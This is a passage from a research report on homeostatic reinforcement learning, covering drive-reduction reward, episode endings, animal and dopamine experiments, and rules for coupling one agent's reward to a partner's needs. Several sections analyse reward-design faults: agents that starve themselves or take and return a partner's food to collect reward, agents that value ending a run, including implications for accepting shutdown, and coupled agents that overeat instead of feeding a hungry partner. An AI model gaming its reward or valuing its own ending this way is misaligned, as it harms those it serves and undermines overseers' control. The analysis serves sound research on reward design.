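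The two parts of the reward can differ greatly in size. With γ = 0.99, a pellet that takes the drive from 9 to 4 brings a reward of 5, which is 5.04 of shaping minus a penalty of 0.04. Shaping makes up almost all of the reward on a single step, but the small penalty determines what is worth doing in the long run. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and only shaping is left, which is why all the hill walks give the same total reward.

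### Causing a need in order to relieve it

An agent rewarded for relieving a need can't gain by creating one first, because the reward for relieving it comes later and is discounted. Suppose a rat at its set point uses two units of energy and then eats to replace them, so that its drive rises from 0 to 4 and returns to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rise gives a reward of −4 and the fall one step later gives 4, discounted to 3.6, for a total of −0.4. If the rat stays hungry for ten steps before eating, the total is −2.6. In general, raising the drive by X for k steps produces a net loss of (1 − γᵏ)X, which is positive for any γ below 1.

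If a designer instead rewards the agent for falls in drive and ignores the rises, the same detour earns +3.6, and an agent that repeats it forever collects 18.9. The agent then has an incentive to starve itself repeatedly, for much the same reason that the cyclist rode in circles.

The danger is greater when the agent's reward also depends on a partner's drive. An agent rewarded only for reducing its partner's drive could gain reward by taking the partner's food away and handing it back. It loses reward overall by doing this if increases in the partner's drive are penalised as much as decreases are rewarded, and if that drive affects its reward the whole time.

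The agent may not lose much, though. With γ = 0.99, going from the set point to a drive of 4 and back a step later lowers the return by only 0.04. The agent would therefore gain by causing a need and then relieving it if this brought a side benefit that added more than 0.04, such as a shorter route or a small task reward. At γ = 1, causing and relieving a need doesn't lower the return at all. Designers often choose a γ close to 1 to make their agents far-sighted, but this also weakens the deterrent.

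### What happens when the run ends early

The argument so far assumes that the agent lives forever. Many simulations stop after a fixed number of steps or when the agent dies, and no reward follows. The published proof covers such a stop only if the agent is at its set point when it happens. The extension below was derived for this report.

If the last step takes the agent to a drive of D_T, no later step gives any of D_T back, so it counts in full:

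total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

The final term equals what the original equation would subtract if the drive stayed at D_T on every step from T onwards. Stopping with no further reward therefore has the same value as staying at D_T forever.

In a run limited to 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the last drive carries 37% of the weight in the average. An agent can therefore do well by ending the run near its set point, even if it was far from it for much of the run. A designer can avoid this by having the agent treat the time limit as an interruption and estimate the reward that would have followed.

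If an agent regulates one variable and dies when its energy deficit reaches 4, it ends at a drive of 16. This is the highest drive it can reach, so no future within the limits can be worse than death. This no longer holds with two variables. Under the joint drive function with n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that dies of hunger with its water at the set point also ends at a drive of 16. An agent with deficits of 3.5 in both energy and water is still alive, but its drive is 17.3, so by this measure it is worse off than the dead one.

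The agent's condition also affects whether it gains by stopping. Continuing is worth the present drive minus the discounted average of future drive, and stopping is worth zero. Suppose an agent's drive will alternate between 0 and 4 indefinitely, with γ = 0.9. Continuing is worth +2.1 when the agent is hungry and −2.1 when it has just eaten, so it does better to stop after eating. At the set point, drive can only rise, so an agent there gains by stopping if it faces any future need. This affects whether a machine would accept shutdown, and a designer who couples agents must also decide how each agent values its partner's death.

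The designer can change how bad an ending is by adding a penalty on the last step. A penalty of P makes the end equivalent to being stuck at D_T + P. The usual correction from shaping theory is harmful here. As *Reward Shaping* explains, shaping over a limited number of steps needs a matching term at the end to stay neutral. For this reward, that means adding a reward equal to the agent's final drive when it stops. The total then includes no cost for anything after the end, so death counts as perfect health.

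### Rewarding changes or rewarding levels

Instead of rewarding changes in drive, a designer could give the agent a reward of minus its drive at every step. If the agent runs forever, this *level* reward ranks policies the same way as the homeostatic reward, because the homeostatic total is D₀ plus 1 − γ times the level total. The table compares these two rewards and the faulty one that ignores rises in drive, for γ = 0.9.

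| Course of the drive | Fall in drive, with rises negative | Falls only | Minus the drive at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 4, then 0 forever | −0.4 | 3.6 | −4 |
| 0, 4, 0, 4, … forever | −2.1 | 18.9 | −21.1 |
| 4 forever | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 4, 9, then death | −5 | 0 | −9 |

The equivalence does not hold in the bottom two rows. Under the level reward, an agent with a moderate, permanent need scores much higher by dying quickly (−9) than by living on (−40). The homeostatic reward ranks living on above dying quickly.

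Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best. Their agents had simulated bodies and had to control their own movements in fine detail. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, reached the same conclusion in a longer study, for which they built two benchmark environments. The trained agents changed their behaviour as their internal state changed.

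The two rewards agree on the best policy when no episode ends early, so any advantage of the homeostatic reward has to come from early endings or from easier learning. Early endings could matter wherever agents can die, for the reason in the table. Learning could be easier because the totals differ so much in size. With γ = 0.99, an agent that lives at a constant drive of 4 has a total of −400 under the level reward and 0 under the homeostatic reward. A new learner usually starts with estimates near zero, which are a much better first guess for the homeostatic total.

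If so, better initial estimates should have the same effect. *Reward Shaping* cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that a learner can gain the benefits of shaping by adding the potential to its initial estimates. An agent that receives only the penalty (1 − γ)D, and initially values every state at −D, should then learn much as a homeostatic agent does. The practical gain from shaping varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary reward shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

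Levels can work too. Laurencon and colleagues rebuilt the theory in continuous time, partly because in the earlier version the body stayed as it was whenever the agent did nothing, so that an agent could reach its set point once and stop. They also objected that the old discount factor counted actions and took no account of how long each one lasted. In their version the reward is minus the rate at which the drive is changing, and the central result becomes

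V = D + ln(γ) × J

where V is the total discounted reward, D is the present drive and J is the discounted sum of future drive. The logarithm of γ is negative, so more reward again means less deviation. For γ = 0.9 it is −0.105, close to the −0.1 of the step-by-step version.

After showing that the two aims agree, they dropped the reward from the learning procedure. Their agent uses neural networks to predict its future drive and how its actions will change its body and surroundings. It then picks the action with the lowest predicted future drive. The agent walks, runs, sleeps and tires in a simulated enclosure with resources at fixed spots. After training, it predicted the least future drive near whichever resource it lacked.

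*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. After about 3,000 steps neither internal level fell below 1 again, and by 14,000 steps the agent was going straight to the resource it needed. The agent learned from its level of drive, and no second agent was trained on differences in drive, so the experiment can't show which signal is better. The simulation ran indefinitely, whereas an earlier foraging study by Arikawa and colleagues stopped each run when the internal state strayed too far. An agent that learns from its level of drive therefore could not gain by dying to end the run.

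## Objections to drive reduction and what animal experiments show

The proof that homeostatic reward keeps an ideal agent near its set point doesn't show that animals have such a reward. Hull's theory lost support because experimenters kept finding that animals could learn without relieving a need, or learn little when a need was relieved. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also treats relief as the source of reward, so it has to explain the same results.

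### Food and water that bypass the mouth

If a fall in drive is what rewards an animal, how food enters the body shouldn't matter. In 1952 the psychologists Neal Miller and M. L. Kessen tested this on hungry rats with a fistula, a tube leading straight into the stomach. The rats received an injection of milk through the tube on one side of a T-shaped maze and salt water on the other. They learned to choose the milk, but rats that drank their milk learned faster. Two years earlier, Sheffield and Roby had found that hungry rats learned even when the reward supplied no energy. Their rats learned to run for a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value.

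A 1969 experiment by David McFarland separated reward from satiety more cleanly. Keramati and Gutkin, who simulated it in 2014, describe how thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a fistula in the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The drinking group pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down as their thirst faded. The fistula group never took to the yellow key, although pecking it would have ended their thirst. When McFarland delivered water by both routes in varying proportions, the birds stopped after the same total amount whatever the mixture.

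Keramati and Gutkin's reply is that the brain doesn't wait for digestion. It calculates the reward from an estimate of the outcome, based on taste and smell. If K̂ is the estimate, the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body changes by the true amount, K. The table applies this to an animal with a deficit of 3 and a drive equal to the square of the deficit.

| Outcome | True effect, K | Sensed effect, K̂ | Fall in drive | Reward |
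|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water by mouth | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Half by mouth, half by fistula | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Water by fistula | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Saccharin, for a hungry animal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The simulation reproduces the behaviour of both groups of birds, but Keramati and Gutkin had set the sensed effect of fistula water to zero in advance. They also make a new prediction that an animal should respond faster and become full sooner as the share of water arriving by mouth increases.

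An estimate of zero can't be right in every case, because Miller and Kessen's rats learned from milk they never tasted. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues also reported that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water. Animals can evidently learn from what happens after they swallow, so later experience must be able to correct the estimate.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) adds such a correction. Its simulated rats start with an innate estimate of how a salty taste will affect their sodium level, and after each drink they move the estimate part of the way towards the true effect. Real rats that are short of sodium drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, because the two taste alike, but they mostly avoid potassium chloride.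 Simulated rats offered sodium and potassium learned the true value of sodium, but those offered sodium and lithium learned only about half of it, because a single estimate had to cover both a liquid that restored sodium and one that didn't.

Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The simulated rats' estimate is too low for sodium and too high for lithium, even though the learning rule works properly. Duriez and colleagues predict that rats offered only lithium would drink it for a while and then stop.

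The proof holds only if the rat's estimate of the fall in drive is unbiased. An unbiased estimate of how much a mouthful adds isn't always enough, because the drive function is curved. Suppose a rat with a deficit of 1 takes a mouthful that adds one unit, but senses it as nothing half the time and as two units the other half. The estimate is correct on average, but sensing nothing leaves an apparent deficit of 1 and sensing two units leaves an apparent surplus of 1, so the drive never seems to fall. The rat gets no reward for a mouthful that should have produced a reward of 1.

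### Acting before there is a deficit

Animals often eat before their energy runs low, shiver at a signal that cold is coming, and release insulin before a meal begins. These anticipatory responses are a problem for any theory in which a present need causes behaviour. The problem is worse for drive reduction when the response itself moves the body away from its set point.

In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented a distinctive cue first. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because the rats had learned to warm up in advance.

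Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. The ethanol arrived an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the falls in drive over the next 24 hours, and the agents learned to warm up.

For example, suppose ethanol lowers an animal's temperature by 2 units for one step, and warming up raises it by 1 unit on that step and the step before. The drive before, during and after the ethanol is then 0, 4 and 0 without warming, and 1, 1 and 0 with it. For γ = 0.9, the total reward is −0.36 without warming and −0.19 with it. Warming is better whenever γ is above one third.

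This is the most convincing defense of the theory, because it leaves the definition of reward unchanged. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn to prepare voluntarily in this way, such as by pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

Animals also rely on anticipation to stop drinking. Augustine notes in a doctoral thesis on thirst circuits that the body takes 15 to 30 minutes to start absorbing water, so an animal must stop long before its blood has recovered. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* reports recordings from the subfornical organ, a brain region that senses dehydration, and concludes that this region helps regulate thirst in advance. In the 2014 simulations, by contrast, every drink changes the internal state at once. For thirst, at least, H has to include the brain's forecast of the body's state, so that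 drive can fall before the body has recovered.

Animals also have to avoid some states without ever experiencing them, since an animal can't learn that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit at a time. Long runs of steps away from the set point are unlikely, and each step away is punished, which makes the next one less likely. On average the agents reached the set point, but the most extreme deviation was 61 units. If a deviation of 45 units had been fatal, some agents would have died while learning.

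### Money and signals

People and animals work for things that don't feed them, such as money or a light that predicts food. Hull covered such cases with a corollary, but Keramati and Gutkin argue that drive reduction alone doesn't explain how they come about. Reinforcement learning explains this because the value of food spreads back to whatever predicts it.

This reply works well for the light, whose value should fall when the animal is full. Money is harder to explain, because people whose bodily needs are met still want more of it. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which then act as set points. That may describe some people's behaviour, but it weakens the theory, because if a theorist can add a set point for anything people pursue, reward is again defined as whatever people seek.

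### Tasty food and brain stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever repeatedly for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, although this relieved no known need. Very palatable food raises a similar difficulty for drive reduction because animals eat it even when they are full. Stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives much of the brain's dopamine, makes animals eat more, especially of fatty food. *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety* (Zhu and Sternson, 2025) identified dopamine neurons that promote this kind of eating against the body's satiety signals.

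A mistaken estimate of the food's energy can't explain eating when full. It can make saccharin attractive to a hungry rat, but for a rat at its set point, food that seems to supply a unit of energy has a reward of −1. Keramati and Gutkin therefore need the fixed bonus for tasty food described earlier, which they call T:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

When drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy each mouthful adds. A bonus of 2 raises the set point by 1 if each mouthful adds one unit of energy, but by 2 if it adds half a unit, so the less nourishing food leads to more overeating. Keramati and Gutkin also point out that the animal behaves as if it had underestimated its own energy by the same amount.

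The formula describes overeating well enough, and simulated agents also chose the palatable food over ordinary food with the same energy content. But the bonus is a reward for something other than a fall in drive, and the critics had argued that such rewards exist. Redescribing the bonus as a higher set point doesn't help much, because an animal offered two foods with different bonuses would need two set points for the same energy level. Brain stimulation is the extreme case, since K = 0 means that every press is worth T and the animal is never sated.

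### Set points that move or don't exist

Some researchers doubt that the body has set points. A tank that gains 10 litres of water an hour and leaks 10% of its contents an hour will settle at 100 litres, though nothing in it represents that figure. On the "settling point" view, body weight likewise stays steady because opposing influences balance.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be rewritten as one with a drive function whose lowest point is the settling point. For the tank, this function could be the square of the distance from 100 litres. However, if the inflow rises to 12 litres an hour, the tank settles at 120 litres, whereas a system with a set point of 100 litres would let out more water to stay there. The two accounts therefore predict different responses to a change in surroundings, even if the same equation describes both before the change.

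Another view, *allostasis*, accepts set points but holds that the body moves them to meet expected demands. A cue that predicts cold might raise the temperature set point from 37°C to 38°C, creating a deficit that makes the animal warm up early. Keramati and Gutkin explain the same behaviour with a fixed set point and learning. They argue that under allostasis, animals can prepare only by reflex, so an animal that learned to press a lever for warmth would be evidence against it. This argument is weaker against a theory that combines a moving set point with reinforcement learning, as Keramati and colleagues later did in a model of cocaine addiction.

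If the set point moves, the total reward also depends on whether the calculation includes changes in drive caused by the set point itself. Suppose an agent's energy is 10 and its set point rises from 10 to 12. The agent eats two units and receives a reward of 4. The set point then returns to 10, and the agent burns off two units and receives another 4. If the calculation ignores changes caused by the set point, the rewards total 8 before discounting, and the agent gains from having an unstable target. If it includes them, each shift subtracts 4 and the total is zero. The proof then still holds, but it only guarantees that the agent stays near its set point, wherever that has moved.

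### Incentive salience

Berridge's criticism goes further, because he holds that need works mainly by making things attractive and that relief from need plays no part in creating this attraction. On his *incentive salience* theory, the brain systems that make an animal want food are partly separate from those that make it enjoy food. In the mathematical version, the animal stores the value of a cue. When it meets the cue again, it multiplies that value by a factor for its current bodily state.

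In 2013 Robinson and Berridge trained rats to associate a lever with an unpleasantly strong salt solution, and the rats turned away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in their new state. This rules out the simplest kind of learning, in which an agent stores only how good or bad the lever has been. It doesn't rule out homeostatic reward, because an agent that remembers that the lever brings salt can calculate how much the salt would reduce its new drive.

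Keramati and Gutkin object that the multiplier fails for the ethanol rats. The rats' temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so they have no present need to warm up. This is a fair objection to a multiplier that depends only on present need.

The evidence on dopamine is mixed. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, note that in Berridge's experiments changes in dopamine affected how animals sought food but not their facial reactions to its taste. But blocking dopamine receptors shortens bursts of licking, another measure of how much an animal likes a taste. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that brief bursts of dopamine drive behaviour as well as learning, which fits Berridge's view better than the idea that dopamine is only a learning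 signal.

### Dopamine responses that change with need

If dopamine carries the reward prediction error, recording it should reveal what the brain treats as reward. But most of the evidence doesn't favour drive reduction over its rivals. For example, incentive salience and the older multiplicative rule also predict a larger dopamine response to food in hungry animals.

Hsu, Bazzino and colleagues (2020), in *Thirst recruits phasic dopamine signaling through subfornical organ neurons*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had learned a cue for water. Thirst increased the neurons' response to the cue, but hunger did not. Artificially raising or lowering activity in the subfornical organ changed the response in the same direction.

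*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to two needs, using 11 mice and separate tones for food and water. In thirsty mice, the dopamine response peaked at 8.4 standard deviations above baseline for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, it peaked at 4.6 for the water tone and 7.6 for the food tone. Stimulating hunger neurons in well-fed mice increased the response to the food tone beyond its level in real hunger but did not change the response to the water tone.

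These results count against Hull's single, general drive, but they also give little support to the modern prediction that one need lowers the value of satisfying another. In individual neurons, the response to the water tone averaged 1.93 in mice with no deprivation and 1.57 in hungry mice. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to mean much. The response in undeprived mice is also hard to reconcile with pure drive reduction, which gives food and water no value at the set point, though these mice may not have been exactly at theirs.

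Need also affects what an animal learns. van Swieten and Bogacz describe an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which a cue preceded an infusion of salt solution into rats' mouths. Rats trained and tested while short of sodium had a dopamine response to the cue. Rats trained with normal sodium and tested when short of it had a dopamine response to the salt but not the cue, as if they had learned nothing about the cue. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that approached the salt lever the first time they needed sodium. Dopamine may not have been responsible for their approach, or they may have learned more because the salt in that experiment was much stronger.

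Ozawa and colleagues ran a more demanding test by looking for responses that change sign. They gave mice single drops of water or salt solution when they were short of water, then short of salt, then short of water again. In thirsty mice, dopamine activity rose in response to water. In response to strong salt solution, it rose briefly and then fell below baseline. In salt-deprived mice the pattern reversed, with a rise for salt and a fall for water. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens changed in the same way.

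A homeostatic model with two variables, water and sodium, reproduced the pattern. In the model, a thirsty mouse got a small reward from the weaker salt solution, because the benefit of the water outweighed the harm of the salt, and a punishment from the stronger one. A multiplier that is never negative can't turn a reward into a punishment, so the results favour a reward that depends on the direction of the deviation. However, the real mice responded within seconds, long before their bodies could have absorbed anything, so they were responding to taste, and the results don't show that relief produces the reward.

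*Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* shows that these taste responses depend on experience. Sucrose normally raises dopamine activity, but it lowered that activity after experimenters paired it with illness. The effect grew with repeated pairings and faded when the illness stopped. This fits a learned estimate, but any theory in which tastes acquire value from their consequences would also predict it.

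Duriez and colleagues compared their model with dopamine recordings as well as behaviour. They fitted it to one behavioural result, that sodium-deprived rats offered both sodium and potassium solutions drank only about a tenth of their total from the potassium. The fitted model then reproduced the dopamine response to sodium and lithium but not potassium, and the smaller response to the last five infusions of sodium than to the first five. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the recordings came from only five or six animals per group and the comparison rescaled both the model's output and the data to the same starting height. With so few animals, finding no significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that they match.

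Newer results also raise doubts about the shape of the drive function. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) gave sodium-deprived rats repeated infusions of salt solution. In the rats that received enough to satisfy them, dopamine responses dropped sharply just before behaviour changed. The drop came only after the infusions had supplied about as much sodium as the rats would have lost.

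The timing of the change in dopamine responses fits a set point well, but its sharpness fits less well, because a drive that rises with the square of the deficit predicts a gradual decline. A drive equal to the Euclidean distance from the set point fits better, since it keeps the reward for a single need constant until the deficit is gone. Earlier averages may have shown a gradual decline because they combined rats that switched abruptly at different times. If so, the condition n > m, which Keramati and Gutkin chose to match behaviour, doesn't describe dopamine responses to sodium.

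### Learning from relief itself

A test of drive reduction has to separate the effect of relieving a need from the effect of taste. One method is to create a need artificially and then remove it. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that stimulating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ is negatively reinforcing, so animals learn to do what stops it. This is close to Hull's 1949 idea that reinforcement comes from a drop in the sensory signal of a need.

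Hunger may work differently. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* found that stimulating hunger neurons before food was available made mice eat more after the stimulation had stopped. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour before water was available had no such effect, although stimulating them while water was present produced about 508 licks, compared with 3 in control mice. The lasting effect of stimulating hunger neurons looks more like the increase in attraction that Berridge describes than the removal of something unpleasant.

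The strongest evidence for drive reduction comes from Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*. They deprived mice of water overnight, let them drink for five minutes, and recorded individual dopamine neurons. About 22% of the neurons responded during licking. A second wave of activity, in 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the water bottle was gone. Water pumped directly into the stomach produced a similar wave, which lasted about half an hour, but drinking a salt solution that dehydrates the body did not. In injection experiments, the neurons became more active as the blood was diluted and less active as it became more concentrated.

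Grove and colleagues then tested whether mice learn from this delayed signal. They gave the mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other an infusion of salt solution, so the mice couldn't tell from the taste which drink would rehydrate them. After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour paired with water.

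In another version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes per session, and the experimenters used light to switch off the dopamine neurons from minute 10 to minute 60. These mice learned no preference, while control mice did. The silencing left the taste, the licking and the dopamine released during drinking intact, but it removed the dopamine response to becoming hydrated. Without that response, the mice didn't learn which drink had hydrated them.

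This is good evidence that relieving a need can teach an animal what to drink. It also shows how the brain could correct the estimate K̂ when the true effect arrives many minutes after the taste. It supports the exact formula less clearly. Mice that were not deprived still responded to water in the stomach, though less strongly, whereas the formula predicts a punishment for an animal at its set point. But those mice may have been slightly thirsty.

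The circuit also looks more like the multiplicative rule. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus carried information about hydration to the dopamine system, while thirst neurons in the subfornical organ controlled how strongly the dopamine neurons responded to it. Even if animals will work to end the thirst signal, Ozawa and colleagues add that quieting the thirst neurons alone doesn't trigger dopamine release.

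The learning also depended on flavour. Grove and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train animals to work for fluid delivered only to the stomach had failed, and they chose flavours because flavours are normally closely tied to drinking. Their mice learned to value a taste that came before relief, while McFarland's birds, which got the relief without the taste, never learned to peck the yellow key.

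## Three ways to add a partner's variables

The theory so far deals with one body. To make a partner's relief rewarding, a designer has to let the partner's deviations change the agent's own drive. This is called *homeostatic coupling*. The designer can add the partner's drive to the agent's, put both agents' deviations into one drive function, or change the internal state that the agent senses as its own. The choice determines whether hunger makes an agent more or less interested in helping.

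In the examples below, each agent regulates only its energy, with n = 4 and m = 2, so an uncoupled agent's drive is the square of its deficit. An agent's own deficit is a, its partner's is b, and the coupling weight w is 0.5 unless stated otherwise. The calculations are original to this report.

### Adding the partner's drive

In *additive coupling*, the agent's drive is its own drive plus w times the partner's:

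D = D_own + w × D_partner

Yoshida and Man use this rule with w = 0.5. In their simplest environment, energy is either High or Low, and drive is surprise, calculated from desired probabilities of 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. An agent's own drive is therefore 0.05 at High energy and 3.00 at Low. The agent receives a reward of 2.94 for going from Low to High, and half of that, 1.47, for bringing its partner from Low to High. The formula adds the agents' drives, although Yoshida and Man describe it as coupling their internal states. Coupling the states themselves leads to quite different behaviour.

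The reward is still the fall in drive. Because the two drives are simply added, it splits into two parts:

r = [D_own(t) − D_own(t+1)] + w × [D_partner(t) − D_partner(t+1)]

The first bracket is the agent's own homeostatic reward, and the second is its partner's. Additive coupling therefore gives the agent a bonus equal to w times its partner's homeostatic reward. Writing that bonus directly into the reward would train an identical agent, unless the agent can also sense its combined drive.

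The proof that reward-seeking keeps an agent near its set point still holds, because it works for any drive as long as the reward is the reduction in that drive. With additive coupling, the policy that earns the most reward minimizes the discounted sum of the agent's own drive plus w times the partner's. The earlier conditions apply to both bodies, so in an endless run the partner's drive must also stay bounded.

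For example, suppose the agent has a deficit of 1, the partner has a deficit of 2, and there is one unit of food. The combined drive is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If nothing changes afterwards, giving the food away lowers the combined drive to 1.5, for a total reward of 1.5, while eating it lowers the combined drive to 2, for a total reward of 1. The agent should therefore give the food away.

The agent also receives reward for changes it did not cause. If the partner finds a meal by itself and its deficit falls from 2 to 1, the agent gets a reward of 1.5 even if it did nothing. This doesn't change the best policy when the agent's actions don't affect the partner's success, but it can make it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions helped.

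### Using one drive function for both agents

In *joint-distance coupling*, the partner's deviations go into the same sum as the agent's own, under the same root:

D = (Σ |own deviation|ⁿ + w × Σ |partner's deviation|ⁿ)^(1/m)

This treats the partner's energy like another variable in the agent's own body. When each agent has one variable, the drive in the examples is √(a⁴ + 0.5b⁴).

Because of the root, one need reduces the reward for meeting another, as when thirst lowered the rat's reward from a pellet in the earlier example. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper describes this effect correctly in words but prints the inequality with its sign reversed. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues has the right sign. In a joint-distance agent, the same effect occurs between the two bodies, so the agent's own hunger reduces its reward for feeding its partner.

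If m = 1, there is no root, so joint-distance coupling is identical to additive coupling. Their difference therefore depends on the interference that Keramati and Gutkin included to match animal behaviour.

### Changing the state that the agent senses

In *state coupling*, the partner's deviation shifts the internal state that the agent senses as its own. If deficits are positive and surpluses negative, the agent's felt deficit is

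felt deficit = a + w × b

and its drive is the square of the felt deficit. An agent with a deficit of 1 and a partner with a deficit of 2 has a felt deficit of 2, so its drive is 4. It cannot tell from the felt deficit alone how much of the need is its own.

Emotional contagion, in which one animal's distress raises another's, is closer to state coupling than to the other two rules. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that mice whose stress state came to match that of a cagemate in pain groomed the cagemate and licked its injury. Both the matching and the care depended on amygdala neurons that respond to the hormone vasopressin. These neurons connect to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons, and the researchers concluded that the vasopressin-responsive neurons drive care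 through positive reinforcement. The experiment supports a link between a shared state and helping, but it doesn't show that the mouse's brain adds its partner's need to its own.

### The reward for helping

Suppose the agent can reduce its partner's deficit from 2 to 1 without increasing its own deficit. The table compares the agent's reward for doing this with its reward for eating one unit of food while its partner's deficit stays at 2.

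| Agent's own deficit | Additive: help | Additive: eat | Joint-distance: help | Joint-distance: eat | State: help | State: eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.12 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.84 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.41 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 7 |

Under additive coupling, helping gives a reward of 1.5 regardless of the agent's own deficit, because the agent's own drive cancels out. Under joint-distance coupling, the reward falls from 1.78 when the agent's own deficit is 1 to 0.41 when it is 3. Under state coupling, the reward rises from 1.75 to 3.75 over the same range, because the agent's own hunger raises the felt deficit to a steeper part of the drive curve, where the same reduction gives a larger reward.

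This last effect occurs because the drive function is curved. If drive rose linearly with the felt deficit, as it does for one variable when n = m, state coupling would give 0.5 for this act of helping however hungry the agent itself was.

The same weight also couples the agents more strongly under some rules than others. For an agent at its set point, helping gives a reward of 3w under additive coupling, 3√w under joint-distance coupling and 3w² under state coupling. With w = 0.5, the partner's need counts 50%, 71% or 25% as much, respectively, as the same need in the agent itself. However, the weight does not affect whether the agent's own hunger raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the reward for helping.

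An agent that finds helping more rewarding when hungry will not necessarily help more, because hunger also makes its own food more rewarding. In the table, the state-coupled agent would always rather eat than help. The additive and joint-distance agents give the food away when their own deficit is 1 but keep it when the deficit is 2 or 3. An experiment in which hungry animals share less food therefore can't distinguish between the rules. Distinguishing them requires a form of help that the animal could not use for itself.

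The rules also differ in how a partner's hunger affects the agent's own appetite. Suppose the agent has a deficit of 1. If the partner is at its set point, a unit of food is worth 1 to the agent under every rule. If the partner has a deficit of 2, the food is still worth 1 under additive coupling, but 0.17 under joint-distance coupling and 3 under state coupling. An experimenter could distinguish the rules by measuring how hard an animal works for its own food when its cagemate is hungry.

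This effect also helps answer whether coupling differs from a social bonus. The agent in Sanyal (2026), *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, chooses actions only by their predicted effect on its own internal state, which the partner's distress affects. Sanyal contrasts this with adding a separate term for the partner's welfare to the agent's objective. The two are the same equation under additive coupling, but they differ under state coupling with a curved drive, because the partner's need then changes the value of everything the agent does for itself.

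### A fault in state coupling

State coupling has a serious fault when surpluses can cancel deficits, because an agent can then earn more reward by overeating than by feeding its hungry partner. If an agent is at its set point and its partner has a deficit of 2, the agent's felt deficit is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its drive is 1. Giving the partner a unit of food lowers the felt deficit to 0.5 and the drive to 0.25, for a reward of 0.75. If the agent eats the food itself, its surplus of 1 cancels the partner's contribution, so the felt deficit and the drive fall to zero and the reward is 1.

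The same cancellation can hide the agent's own hunger. If the agent has a deficit of 1 and its partner a surplus of 2, the felt deficit is zero, and the agent has no reason to eat.

The proof still holds for this agent, so maximising reward minimises its *felt* drive, but this no longer guarantees that either agent is near its set point. The felt drive is zero whenever the agent's surplus is half its partner's deficit, even if both agents are far from their set points.

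Suppose the two agents are 3 units of energy short in total, and the coupled agent can divide the shortage between them in any way.

| Rule | Agent's own state | Partner's state |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | deficit of 1 | deficit of 2 |
| Joint-distance | deficit of 1.33 | deficit of 1.67 |
| State, surpluses cancel deficits | surplus of 3 | deficit of 6 |
| State, shortfalls counted separately | no deficit | deficit of 3 |

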